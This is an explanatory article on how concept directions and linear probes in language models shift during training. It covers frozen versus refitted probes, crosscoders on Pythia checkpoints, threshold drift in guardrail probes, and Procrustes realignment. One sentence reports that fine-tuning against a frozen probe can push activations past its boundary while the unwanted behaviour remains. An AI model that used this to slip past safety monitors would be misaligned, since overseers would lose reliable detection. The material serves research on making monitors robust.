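# Sudden changes in concept directions at training phase transitions

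## Concept directions, probes and training transitions

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. As it processes a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, and many concepts correspond to directions in the space of those lists. For instance, harmful requests lie further along a certain direction than harmless ones. Researchers use such directions to detect a concept inside a model and to change what the model does. The model learns these directions during training. Some abilities and internal mechanisms grow throughout training, while others appear within a short stretch of it. If the directions move during such a stretch, a detector built beforehand may stop working.

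### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each position in the text the model holds one vector, usually with hundreds or thousands of entries. The values in it are the model's activations. Every layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the total after layer ℓ (leaving out normalisation) as

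h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (attention output + MLP output)

where h₀ is the token's initial embedding and the sum runs over layers 1 to ℓ.

Later layers get the earlier layers' results through this total, so researchers usually look for concepts there. Its individual coordinates have no special role. If someone rotated the whole space, and rotated the weights that write to it and read from it to match, the model would compute the same thing. This isn't true inside an MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. A concept in the total can therefore lie along any direction, and a model could in principle keep exactly the same behaviour while its concept directions turn, though how much this happens in real training is an empirical question.

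### What it means for a concept to be a direction

In a toy model whose residual stream has only two coordinates, harmful requests produce activations that average (3, 2), and harmless requests average (1, 2). The difference is (2, 0), so the concept direction points along the first coordinate. A new request with activation (2.8, 5) projects to 2.8 on that direction, which is closer to the harmful average of 3 than to the harmless average of 1, so it looks harmful. The 5 in the second coordinate may reflect the request's language or length, and it does not affect the projection. In a real model the direction usually has some component on every coordinate, but the arithmetic is the same.

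Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each weight α gives the strength of one concept. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three things people mean by "linear": a simple classifier can read the concept off the activations, adding the direction shifts the model's output, and activations as a whole are sums of such directions. These properties don't always occur together. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples to the idea that all concepts are represented linearly, including concepts that occupy curved surfaces. The weak version of the hypothesis, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) formulates it, is only that some features are approximately linear. This is enough for asking whether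 a given direction turns during training, but it doesn't make the direction unique, since the same model may also carry the concept in other layers or in other forms.

### Finding a direction and using it

The simplest method is to take the difference of class means, as in the toy example. To get a refusal direction, for example, a researcher averages the activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtracts the average on matched prompts that it answers.

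The other common recipe is logistic regression, which fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that sigmoid(w·h + b) gives the probability that the concept is present. This classifier is a linear probe, and w is used as the concept direction. When other concepts interfere little, w lines up with the direction along which the concept varies, but with more interference the two recipes can give different directions. A difference of means picks up anything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts, while logistic regression puts less weight on coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Comparing directions across training therefore requires the same recipe and prompts throughout, or part of the apparent turn in the direction may come from the method.

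Detection means computing the projection or the probe's probability and applying a threshold. Steering means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. The steered activations are h′ = h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength.

Steering is also a way to check probes. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the standard worry that a probe can succeed on information in the activations that plays no part in the model's predictions. If adding the probe's direction to the activations changes the model's behaviour, that is evidence that the direction has a causal role, although the intervention may also disturb other things.

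Probes and steering can become effective at different points in training. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list of paired items, some distracting text, and then a question about one pair. When the model answered wrongly, they steered it from its own answer towards the answer that a probe had decoded. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, this corrected 3 of 324 errors after 1,000 training steps and 174 of 271 at the end of training. At step 8,000 it corrected 56 of 298, but steering towards the true answer corrected 239 of the same errors, so the intervention already worked well when given the right target. The layer they used differed between checkpoints, so the growth over time isn't a clean measurement of any one direction.

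### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers fit a frozen probe once and then apply it unchanged at other points in training. They fit a refitted probe again at each point where they test it. Much of the argument about turning directions relies on comparing the two. Suppose that later in training the toy model's harmful requests average (2, 3) and its harmless ones (2, 1). A refitted probe separates the classes as well as before, now along the second coordinate. The frozen probe still reads the first coordinate, so it gives both classes an average score of 2 and can't separate them. If the refitted probe failed too, the more likely explanation would be that the concept was no longer linearly readable.

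According to Barez and colleagues, a probe fitted at one point in training tends to degrade at another, because the model may organise its activations differently there. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared directions refitted at successive training stages of the open Olmo models. The cosine between the base model's direction and those of its post-trained versions was 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion, or angles of roughly 44 and 34 degrees. Among the post-trained versions, the cosine was at least 0.998, an angle of less than 4 degrees.

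### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Probes need labels, so they only find concepts that someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It encodes an activation h as a list of feature strengths, z = ReLU(Eh + b), and rebuilds the activation from them, ĥ = Dz. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises differences between the rebuilt activation and the original, and the second encourages only a few features to be active at a time. The dictionary D has many more columns than the activation has coordinates. Each column is a feature's decoder vector, the direction that the feature adds when it is active. People work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

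SAEs are hard to compare across training checkpoints. If two SAEs are trained separately at different checkpoints, their dictionaries have no shared numbering, so feature 500 in one has no automatic counterpart in the other. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) address this by starting each SAE from the finished SAE of the previous checkpoint. This takes little compute, but the method itself introduces some continuity, so they also ran comparisons with conventionally trained SAEs.

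A crosscoder deals with the problem differently. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it to follow features across layers and between models, and Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted it to training. It takes the activations aₜ(x) for the same token x from every checkpoint t and computes one shared list of feature strengths:

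f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ(x) + b)

It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations with a separate dictionary, âₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + cₜ. A feature therefore counts as the same feature throughout if it is active on the same inputs, even if its decoder vector changes in length or direction. The vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present at a checkpoint, because the sparsity penalty pushes the length towards zero where the feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations. The angle between the feature's decoder vectors at two checkpoints measures how much its direction changes between them.

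Ge and colleagues checked the lengths of features' decoder vectors against refitted logistic probes. The probes were better at telling whether a feature was active when its vector was longer, with a mean correlation of −0.867 between length and probe error. This supports using length as a measure of strength, but it doesn't test the angles. Memory and compute also limit the method, since both grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

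### Checkpoints and learning-rate schedules

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the optimiser adjusts the weights a little to reduce the prediction error. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step.

During warmup, the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. It may then decline gradually over the rest of the run, or stay flat and fall towards zero only near the end, in a phase called cooldown or annealing. Late in pretraining, developers often switch to a smaller, higher-quality data mix. This stage is called mid-training, and it often coincides with the cooldown. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a run with a short warmup, a long plateau, and then decay together with a change of data. The loss dropped sharply when annealing began. In a run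 like this, it is hard to tell whether the data or the learning rate caused a change in the loss or in a concept direction.

The learning rate also limits how fast directions can move. Xu and colleagues prove that if gradients stay below a bound G and activations change by at most L times the change in the weights, a learning rate below ε/(LG) keeps any activation from shifting by ε or more in one step. Real training only roughly meets these conditions, but the result suggests that a "sudden" turn consists of many small moves that add up over a short stretch of training, and that whether it looks sudden depends on how often checkpoints are saved.

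### The open runs

Most developers publish only a final model, if anything, so this research relies on a few fully open runs. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each in two versions, all trained on public data in a fixed order. Every model has 154 checkpoints: one at initialisation, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run about 300 billion. The learning rate falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, so Pythia has no separate cooldown to study.

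OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, are larger and closer to current practice. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion tokens from a mix rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and a final stage on long documents. They released the intermediate checkpoints and the data for every stage. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used Olmo 3 checkpoints up to step 1,413,814 of pretraining and step 47,600 of mid-training.

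The OLMo runs cover early training less closely than Pythia does. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used a dedicated early-training series for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000, so it can't resolve changes within the first 1,000 steps. Pythia has checkpoints in that range up to step 512, but none between steps 512 and 1,000.

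### Three meanings of "phase transition"

In this literature, a transition is a short stretch of training in which something changes much faster than before or after. The term covers several kinds of event, and it is important to distinguish them by what changes.

The sudden change may be in the model's behaviour. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked whether Pythia-1B preferred sentences in which subject and verb agree. Accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Some such jumps come from the metric, because exact-match accuracy can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. But Barez and colleagues point to sharp changes in continuous measures too, so the metric can't explain all of them.

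A model may form a circuit at a phase transition, meaning a set of components that jointly carry out some computation. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. A circuit can develop at a different pace from the behaviour it produces. In grokking, where a model generalises long after it has fitted its training data, the circuit responsible grows gradually, while test accuracy jumps late in training.

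Or it may be the geometry of the loss landscape, the surface that gives the model's error for every setting of its weights. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate that surface is around the current weights, which is roughly how much the weights can change without raising the error. The LLC's trend over training changes at some known developmental events, though researchers have mostly matched the two after the fact.

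None of these senses of transition refers to concept directions, so it is an open question whether the directions turn at such a transition. They might turn if a new circuit writes its results along new directions and later layers adapt to them. They might not if the circuit reuses existing directions, or if behaviour jumps only because a slowly growing mechanism has passed a threshold. *Crosscoding Through Time* located transitions partly by how similar a model's activations were from one checkpoint to the next, and directions are almost bound to turn at transitions chosen that way. To avoid this circularity, the timing of the transition has to come from something other than the activations. Xu and colleagues found that feature directions keep drifting even after the features' meanings have stabilised, so a turn at a transition means little unless it is clearly faster than the drift before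 and after it.

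## What a turning direction does to an old probe

When the harmfulness direction in the toy model turned by 90 degrees, the frozen probe could no longer separate the classes at all. Turns in real models are often smaller, as between the Olmo base models and their post-trained versions. How much worse the probe performs after a partial turn depends on the angle, the distance between the classes and the noise around them. There is an exact formula for a simple case.

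### The cost of a turn

Suppose the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, and the two class means lie d′σ apart, so that d′ is the separation in units of noise. A frozen probe projects each activation onto a fixed unit vector w. If the line between the class means now makes an angle θ with w, the projected means lie d′σ cos θ apart, while the projected noise still has standard deviation σ.

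The usual score for a probe is its AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). *ROC curve analysis for functional markers* (2024) gives this definition for any fixed direction. The difference between a positive and a negative score is Gaussian, with mean d′σ cos θ and standard deviation √2σ, and the AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

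AUROC = Φ(d′ cos θ / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Angle between old probe and new direction | AUROC at d′ = 3 | AUROC at d′ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 36° | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 84° | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Small turns barely lower an old probe's AUROC, because the cosine changes little near zero degrees. The AUROC then falls faster as the angle grows, and beyond 90 degrees it drops below 0.5 because the probe ranks the classes in the wrong order. A large turn can also be hard to detect when the concept is easy to classify. At d′ = 6, a probe that is 60 degrees off does as well as a perfectly aligned probe at d′ = 3. A high score from an old probe is therefore weak evidence that the direction hasn't turned.

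The formula holds the separation, d′, fixed, but training can change that too. Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked a probe while training a model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The refitted probe still lost about half as much as the frozen one, so a turn can't account for the whole decline. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the gap between the two scores doesn't neatly divide the loss into rotation and lost information.

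Measured angles also contain sampling error. With n examples per class in D dimensions, two independent difference-of-means estimates of the same direction have a cosine of roughly d′² / (d′² + 2D/n). For d′ = 3, D = 2,048 and n = 200, this is 0.31, or an angle of 72 degrees, even though the direction has not turned. In real models the noise is usually larger along some dimensions than others, and estimates can agree much better than this. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which followed concept directions from layer to layer in finished models, split each concept's examples in half and found a cosine of 0.970, or about 14 degrees, between the two estimates at the layer with the clearest signal. A comparison between checkpoints needs a similar split-half baseline. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints reduces the error in the measured angle, because the two estimates then share part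 of their sampling error.

### Correlated noise

If the noise is larger in some directions than in others, the angle alone no longer determines the loss. Write δ for the difference between the class means and Σ for the covariance of the noise. Then

AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw))

The numerator is the separation along the probe, and the denominator contains the noise along it. The same turn can therefore do little harm or lower the AUROC substantially, depending on what else varies along the directions the probe now picks up. For example, suppose the classes are three units apart along the first coordinate, with noise of 1 there, and the probe is 36 degrees off towards the second coordinate. The AUROC is 0.96 if the noise in the second coordinate is also 1, as in the table, but 0.81 if that noise is 3 and 0.98 if it is 0.1.

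The simple formula still works if one rescales the activations so that the noise is equal in every direction, then measures both d′ and θ in the rescaled space. Few studies of training report angles this way. Plain cosines are easier to compare between papers, but they predict less accurately whether a probe will fail.

Correlated noise also affects which direction a refitted probe finds. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) recounts Su and Liu's 1993 result that, for Gaussian classes with equal or proportional covariances, the best linear direction is Fisher's discriminant, which is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. A change in Σ can turn this direction even if the class means haven't moved. A logistic probe may therefore show a turn that a difference of means would miss.

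### A threshold can fail on its own

A detector needs a threshold as well as a direction. If the two classes are centered at −1.5 and +1.5 noise units along the probe and the threshold is at zero, accuracy is 0.93. If training then moves every activation by +3 units along the probe, the classes are centered at 1.5 and 4.5. The ranking hasn't changed, so the AUROC is still 0.98. But the probe now flags 93% of the negative examples along with nearly all the positive ones, and accuracy on balanced classes falls to about 0.53.

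A rotation far too small to affect the AUROC can still ruin the probe's threshold. Suppose the average of all activations lies 30 noise units from the origin, at right angles to the probe. A 6-degree rotation that tips this average towards the probe raises both classes' probe scores by about 3 noise units (30 × sin 6°).

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect on 16 public model updates. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then ran the same probe and threshold on the updated model. In the worst case, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. If the scores are Gaussian with unchanged spread, a shift of only about 1.3 noise units would cause this rise. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across their 18 main comparisons. Across layers, a check based on AUROC caught 1.9%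 of the cases where the flagged share had at least doubled or halved, while a check that estimated the new share from stored benign prompts caught 91.8%.

Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts repairs this failure without new labels. In the first phase of the study, it brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons. Fine-tuning a model to satisfy a frozen probe can also move its activations across the probe's boundary without removing the unwanted behaviour, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports.

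### Shared rotations and changed angles

If all concept directions turn together, as when the whole activation space rotates, every frozen probe can fail even though nothing has changed in how the concepts relate to one another. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment can undo this kind of turn. One runs the same N texts through both checkpoints, subtracts the mean activation from each set, and collects the results in two matrices, Z₁ for the old checkpoint and Z₂ for the new one. The method then looks for the rotation or reflection R that brings them closest:

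R* = argmin ‖Z₁R − Z₂‖, subject to RᵀR = I

*Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the method to aerodynamic data, gives the standard solution R* = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of Z₁ᵀZ₂ (this Σ holds singular values, not the noise covariance). The old probe w becomes R*ᵀw at the new checkpoint. This requires no concept labels. The remaining mismatch, ‖Z₁R* − Z₂‖ / ‖Z₂‖, measures how much of the change was not a rotation.

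A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it can only repair changes that preserve them too. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves an approximate converse, that if two sets of embeddings have nearly the same dot products, some orthogonal map aligns them closely. Such maps can align even separately trained models fairly well. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) took models each trained on a single language and tried to match sentences to their translations using only the activations. It found the right sentence 0.2% of the time without alignment and 88.7% of the time after one Procrustes rotation.

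When concepts turn relative to one another, no single rotation can realign all of their old probes. For example, if the directions for harmfulness and formality start at right angles, and harmfulness turns 40 degrees towards formality while formality stays put, the best single rotation is 20 degrees, which leaves both old probes 20 degrees off. A rotation fitted to whole activations gives most weight to whatever varies most, so it may align most of the space well and still miss a rare concept. Computing the cosines between all pairs of concept directions at each checkpoint is a simple way to distinguish relative turning from a shared rotation, which leaves the cosines unchanged.

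Alignment doesn't necessarily restore a probe's threshold either. In Shire and Kim's main comparisons, the frozen probes already ranked prompts well, so alignment could improve the ranking only a little. After Procrustes alignment, the false-positive rate still differed from its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in 6 of 9 cases in the first phase and 4 of 9 in the second.

### What "abrupt" can mean

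Turned round, the learning-rate bound from Xu and colleagues limits how far an activation x can move in one step. With η for the learning rate, and G and L as their caps on the gradient and on how far activations move relative to the weights,

‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ηLG

and over N steps the activation moves by at most NηLG. The proof is for plain gradient descent. Language models usually train with optimisers such as Adam that rescale each weight's update, so in practice G would have to bound the rescaled update instead. Nobody knows L or G precisely for a real model, and the bound is therefore more useful as an argument than as a number.

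The bound also applies to activations rather than angles. Each of the two class means moves by at most ηLG in a step, so their difference δ moves by at most 2ηLG. If δ is longer than that, its angle changes by at most arcsin(2ηLG / ‖δ‖). When δ is short because the model barely separates the classes yet, a tiny movement can turn it through a large angle. This alone may explain some of the fast turning early in training, so it helps to report the length of δ along with its angle.

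Showing that a turn is abrupt therefore requires comparing the degrees turned per step inside the transition with the rate elsewhere in the run. One way to do this is a circular-shift null, which slides the whole series along the time axis to estimate how often a turn as large would land on the transition by chance.

### How axes and checkpoints create jumps

The same turn can look sudden on a logarithmic axis and gradual on a linear one, or the reverse, though both plots are accurate. Many papers plot training on a logarithmic axis because so much happens early. If a direction turns at a constant rate through Pythia's 143,000 steps, it appears on that axis to stay still for most of the plot and then turn sharply at the end, since half of the turn falls within the last doubling of the step count. If it instead turns by the same angle with every doubling, the logarithmic plot is a straight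 line, but on a linear axis the direction appears to jump early, since 58% of the turn is over by step 1,000, which is 0.7% of the run.

Unevenly spaced checkpoints cause a similar problem. Pythia's checkpoints at steps 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000 are 256, 488 and 1,000 steps apart, and later ones stay 1,000 apart. A direction that turns steadily by 0.02 degrees per step would show angles of about 5, 10 and 20 degrees between successive checkpoints, then stay at 20. On a plot of these angles, the turn would seem to speed up around step 1,000.

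Dividing by the number of steps fixes this example, but it doesn't work if the direction also jitters. In a high-dimensional space, successive random turns are nearly at right angles to one another, so their angles don't simply add. A hundred turns of 5 degrees each total 500 degrees but leave the direction only about 47 degrees from its starting point. A researcher who saved all hundred checkpoints would therefore report a rate more than ten times higher than one who saved only the first and last. Closely spaced early checkpoints can make the direction seem to turn faster early in training than it did, so a fair comparison uses pairs of checkpoints the same number of steps apart. Widely spaced checkpoints can hide a jump if the direction turns back before the next checkpoint.

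Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, tried to detect a transition without a logarithmic axis. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter character-level model on Shakespeare, using five random seeds, and analysed the words it generated over 600 epochs. Between epochs 230 and 250, several statistics of word use changed sharply, including how evenly valid words were spread through the text. The average length of valid words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters around the same time, while the loss curves stayed smooth.

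A change can stand out on a linear axis, but it's less clear that something inside the model changed abruptly. Hong and Hong argue that the change isn't an artefact of the metric because several continuous statistics move together. But these statistics all come from the same generated text and depend on a yes-or-no judgement of whether each string is a valid word. The chance of spelling a three-letter word correctly is roughly the cube of the chance of getting each letter right, so smooth progress on letters can look steep in a count of correct words. Hong and Hong didn't measure internal directions, and they leave the link to internal changes open.

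Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, describes a transition that was an artifact of the measurement method. The method arranges tokens in a ring and repeatedly replaces each one with a token that the model predicts from its neighbours. As the sampling temperature fell, the ring froze at a critical temperature between 0.434 and 0.439. It froze because the most likely prediction in Pythia-410M kept leading to the newline token, which filled 81 of 96 places at the lowest temperature. Adding one start-of-text token to the input cut the dominant token's share from 74% to 24%.

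Vera Zúñiga's remedy is to vary the model while keeping the procedure fixed, then vary the procedure while keeping the model fixed. A second result passed this test. The growth rate of a one-token difference between two copies of the ring was −0.02 at training step 256, 0.07 at step 512 and 0.19 at step 1,000, and it stayed between 0.15 and 0.18 at the later checkpoints. The procedure was identical each time, so the change came from the model, though Vera Zúñiga has this curve only for Pythia. The same test suits concept directions, since a real turn should appear at the same step with different prompts or a different fitting method.

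### Why refitted accuracy misses turns

As in the toy model, a refitted probe can stay just as accurate after the direction turns. Its accuracy also stops being informative once it is near the ceiling.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* shows how early this can happen. It refitted probes at all 37 checkpoints of its OLMo 2 series, using pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Averaged over layers, accuracy was 0.59 at step 0, 0.73 at step 1,000, 0.94 at step 4,000 and still 0.95 at step 36,000. The paper calls the rise step-like at its resolution of 1,000 steps, but these averages rise over several checkpoints. Accuracy rose later and more gradually for subtler moral distinctions, where the context decides whether an act is good or bad.

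To detect changes that the plateau hides, the paper measures fragility. It adds random noise to the activations and records the critical noise, the smallest amount that pushes accuracy below 0.6. In the Gaussian setting, if the class means are Δ apart and the added noise has standard deviation s, accuracy is Φ(Δ / (2√(σ² + s²))). When Δ = 3σ, accuracy falls to 0.6 at an s of about 5.8σ.

The formula also shows the measure's weakness, which is that it depends on the scale of the activations. If all activations double in size, so does the critical noise, although the classes are no better separated relative to their own spread. In the paper's data, most of the representation's apparent increase in brittleness came from the scale. Critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but with each layer's activations rescaled to a standard size, the values were 13.8 and 15.0.

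Fragility can still differ between models whose probes are about equally accurate. The paper fine-tuned an early checkpoint on moral stories, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on general text, and the probes' accuracies ended up between 0.74 and 0.75. With scale controlled, the model trained on repeated statements was the most fragile, though the interval for its difference from the story-trained model only just excluded zero. But a rotation also leaves fragility unchanged, because the added noise is the same in every direction, so a flat fragility curve is no better evidence of a stable direction than a flat accuracy curve.

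In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that researchers often treat a rise in a probe's score as the moment a model acquires a concept, though nobody has independently validated this assumption. Their alternative, Concept Energy, measures how much of the training loss gradient is directed at the concept. They fit a probe at each checkpoint and compute the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the probe's subspace. They divide this by the share expected for a random subspace of the same size, take the logarithm to base 2, and subtract the same quantity for a control probe trained on arbitrary labels.

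One study tested 12 linguistic concepts at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Concept Energy first peaked before the steepest rise in the probe's score for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. About 45% of the Concept Energy curves for individual layers had more than one peak, sometimes with a later peak after the probe's score had levelled off. This is good evidence that training can keep changing how a model represents a concept after the probe's score goes flat.

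The claim about order is weaker. Concept Energy comes first for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model when it is dated by the point where half of its total has accumulated. The steepest rise is also measured per unit of log step, which gives a change at step 10,000 ten times the weight of a change at step 1,000 that is equally fast per step. And because the probe's subspace is new at each checkpoint, Concept Energy can change when the subspace turns, when the gradients change, or both, so it doesn't isolate turns.

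### Principal angles

The direct approach is to compare the refitted probes. For a concept with two classes, this means measuring the angle between two vectors. A probe for several classes spans a subspace, so the equivalent comparison uses principal angles. Their cosines are the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces.

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, did this for nine language tasks over two million training steps of BERT, an older model that learns to fill in masked words. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when most of the tasks improved fastest, subspaces turned by about 45 degrees from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, the turn between checkpoints had fallen to 5 to 20 degrees. Subspaces kept shifting even where probe performance was flat, and the size of the shifts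 didn't simply follow the learning rate.

Because of the spacing problem, these angles greatly understate how much the turning slowed per step. Half of the checkpoints fall in the first 20,000 steps, and the rest are about 70,000 steps apart on average. But each probe reads a learned mixture of layers, and the mixture moved towards higher layers during the same early phase. Some of the 45 degrees may therefore come from the probe changing layers rather than from a turn within a layer.

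The principal angles between models with different random seeds were above 80 degrees. Each model starts from its own arbitrary orientation, so a shared rotation might account for much of the difference, and the large angles don't show that the models learned different things. Small principal angles also don't guarantee that an old probe still works. If the classes swap places along the same line, the angle between the subspaces is zero, but the frozen probe gets nearly every example wrong.

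## Pythia's feature directions turn near step 1,000

The best evidence for an abrupt turn during pretraining comes from Ge and colleagues, who used crosscoders to follow features through Pythia's training. Around step 1,000, most features' directions became nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. Other researchers tracked features in the same family of models with different methods and found slower changes that continued for most of training. The differences in method explain much of this disagreement. However, many of the features barely existed before step 1,000, so they may have appeared then without turning.

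### The crosscoder measurements

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. For each model they used 32 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of the run. Their largest dictionary for the smaller model has 98,304 features, for activations with 768 coordinates. They trained each crosscoder on 800 million tokens of text.

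With Dₜ,ᵢ for feature i's decoder vector at checkpoint t, they trained the crosscoders to minimise

Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ(x) · ‖Dₜ,ᵢ‖)

The first part is the reconstruction error. In the sparsity penalty, Ω rises with a feature's contribution and then levels off, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. The contribution includes the length of the decoder vector because otherwise the crosscoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

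The length also decides whether a feature is on at a given checkpoint. Feature i contributes at checkpoint t only if

zᵢ(x) · ‖Dₜ,ᵢ‖ > τᵢ

where zᵢ(x) is the shared strength before any threshold and τᵢ is a threshold learned for that feature. This lets a feature be absent early in training and present later under the same number. An absent feature keeps a short decoder vector, though, and even a very short vector has a direction.

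Ge and colleagues found that a feature's decoder vectors from before and after about step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal. The vectors then turned more gradually, and at the final checkpoint they were still clearly similar to their directions just after the turn. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, with a cosine typically within about 0.04 of zero, so the early direction is almost no help in predicting the later one. The clear similarity across the remaining 99% of training is unlikely to be due to chance.

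Uneven checkpoint spacing can't explain the turn, because the vectors turned much less over later intervals that were at least as long. However, the checkpoints are too far apart to date the change more precisely than between steps 512 and 2,000.

The published plot shows an average over features, so a value near zero doesn't mean that every feature turned by 90 degrees. The average would be the same if half turned by 60 degrees and half by 120. The plot also covers only what Ge and colleagues call emergent features, which begin to form around step 1,000.

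### How features emerge

Some features already exist in the randomly initialised model. Their decoder vectors suddenly shorten and recover around step 128, then gradually shorten over the rest of training. These features make up most of those in the first two layers of Pythia-160M. In the middle layers, most of the other features are emergent features, whose decoder vectors start growing around step 1,000 and reach full length at very different times.

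Ge and colleagues timed each emergent feature from its first appearance to its peak, to test whether features appear abruptly enough to be the building blocks of phase transitions. Some appeared abruptly, and others grew slowly. Features that another language model scored as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31 across 100 features). A common starting point around step 1,000 therefore doesn't mean that all the features formed together.

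Most features lasted once they formed. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present at a checkpoint if its decoder vector was longer than 0.3, and found that most features were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. This is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, which is 66%, because only 21 checkpoints are at that step or later.

Some of the abruptness comes from the dictionary. Ge and colleagues describe three features that all respond to long passages of repeated text. Each appears suddenly, lasts for a while and vanishes, and their periods don't overlap. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such feature is active at each checkpoint, however large the dictionary is, but a larger dictionary divides the training run among more of them. The model seems to have represented the concept continuously while the crosscoder used different features for it at different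 checkpoints. Ge and colleagues rarely found such splitting, and mostly among features that are active often.

Several checks supported the timing of emergence. Decoder lengths also began rising around step 1,000 in two more Pythia-160M runs with different random seeds and in a GPT-2 model that Stanford researchers trained. Switching to educational web text or halving the number of checkpoints made little difference. Because these checks concern the lengths of the vectors, they support a common starting time for features more strongly than the turn in their directions.

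### The same period in other measurements

*Crosscoding Through Time* compared middle-layer activations between every pair of checkpoints using cosine similarity, a simpler measure that needs no dictionary. In Pythia-1B, the activations changed most between roughly steps 64 and 2,000, while subject–verb agreement accuracy was rising.

Two other models of about the same size also changed early. OLMo-1B showed a first shift at 2 billion tokens, a second at 4 billion and a consolidation near 33 billion, in a run of about 3 trillion. BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, improved sharply at about 6 billion of its 341 billion tokens. In all three models, activations kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. The timings for OLMo and BLOOM are approximate because both have few early checkpoints. Ge and colleagues couldn't repeat their analysis on these model families for the same reason.

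Activation similarity is also an imprecise measure of concept directions, because it falls when all activations shift together, even if no concept direction turns. For example, Xu and colleagues found that in early checkpoints of a small GPT-2 model, even unrelated activations had cosines close to 1, so a large shared component must have dominated them. A change in that component could hide a change in any single concept's direction.

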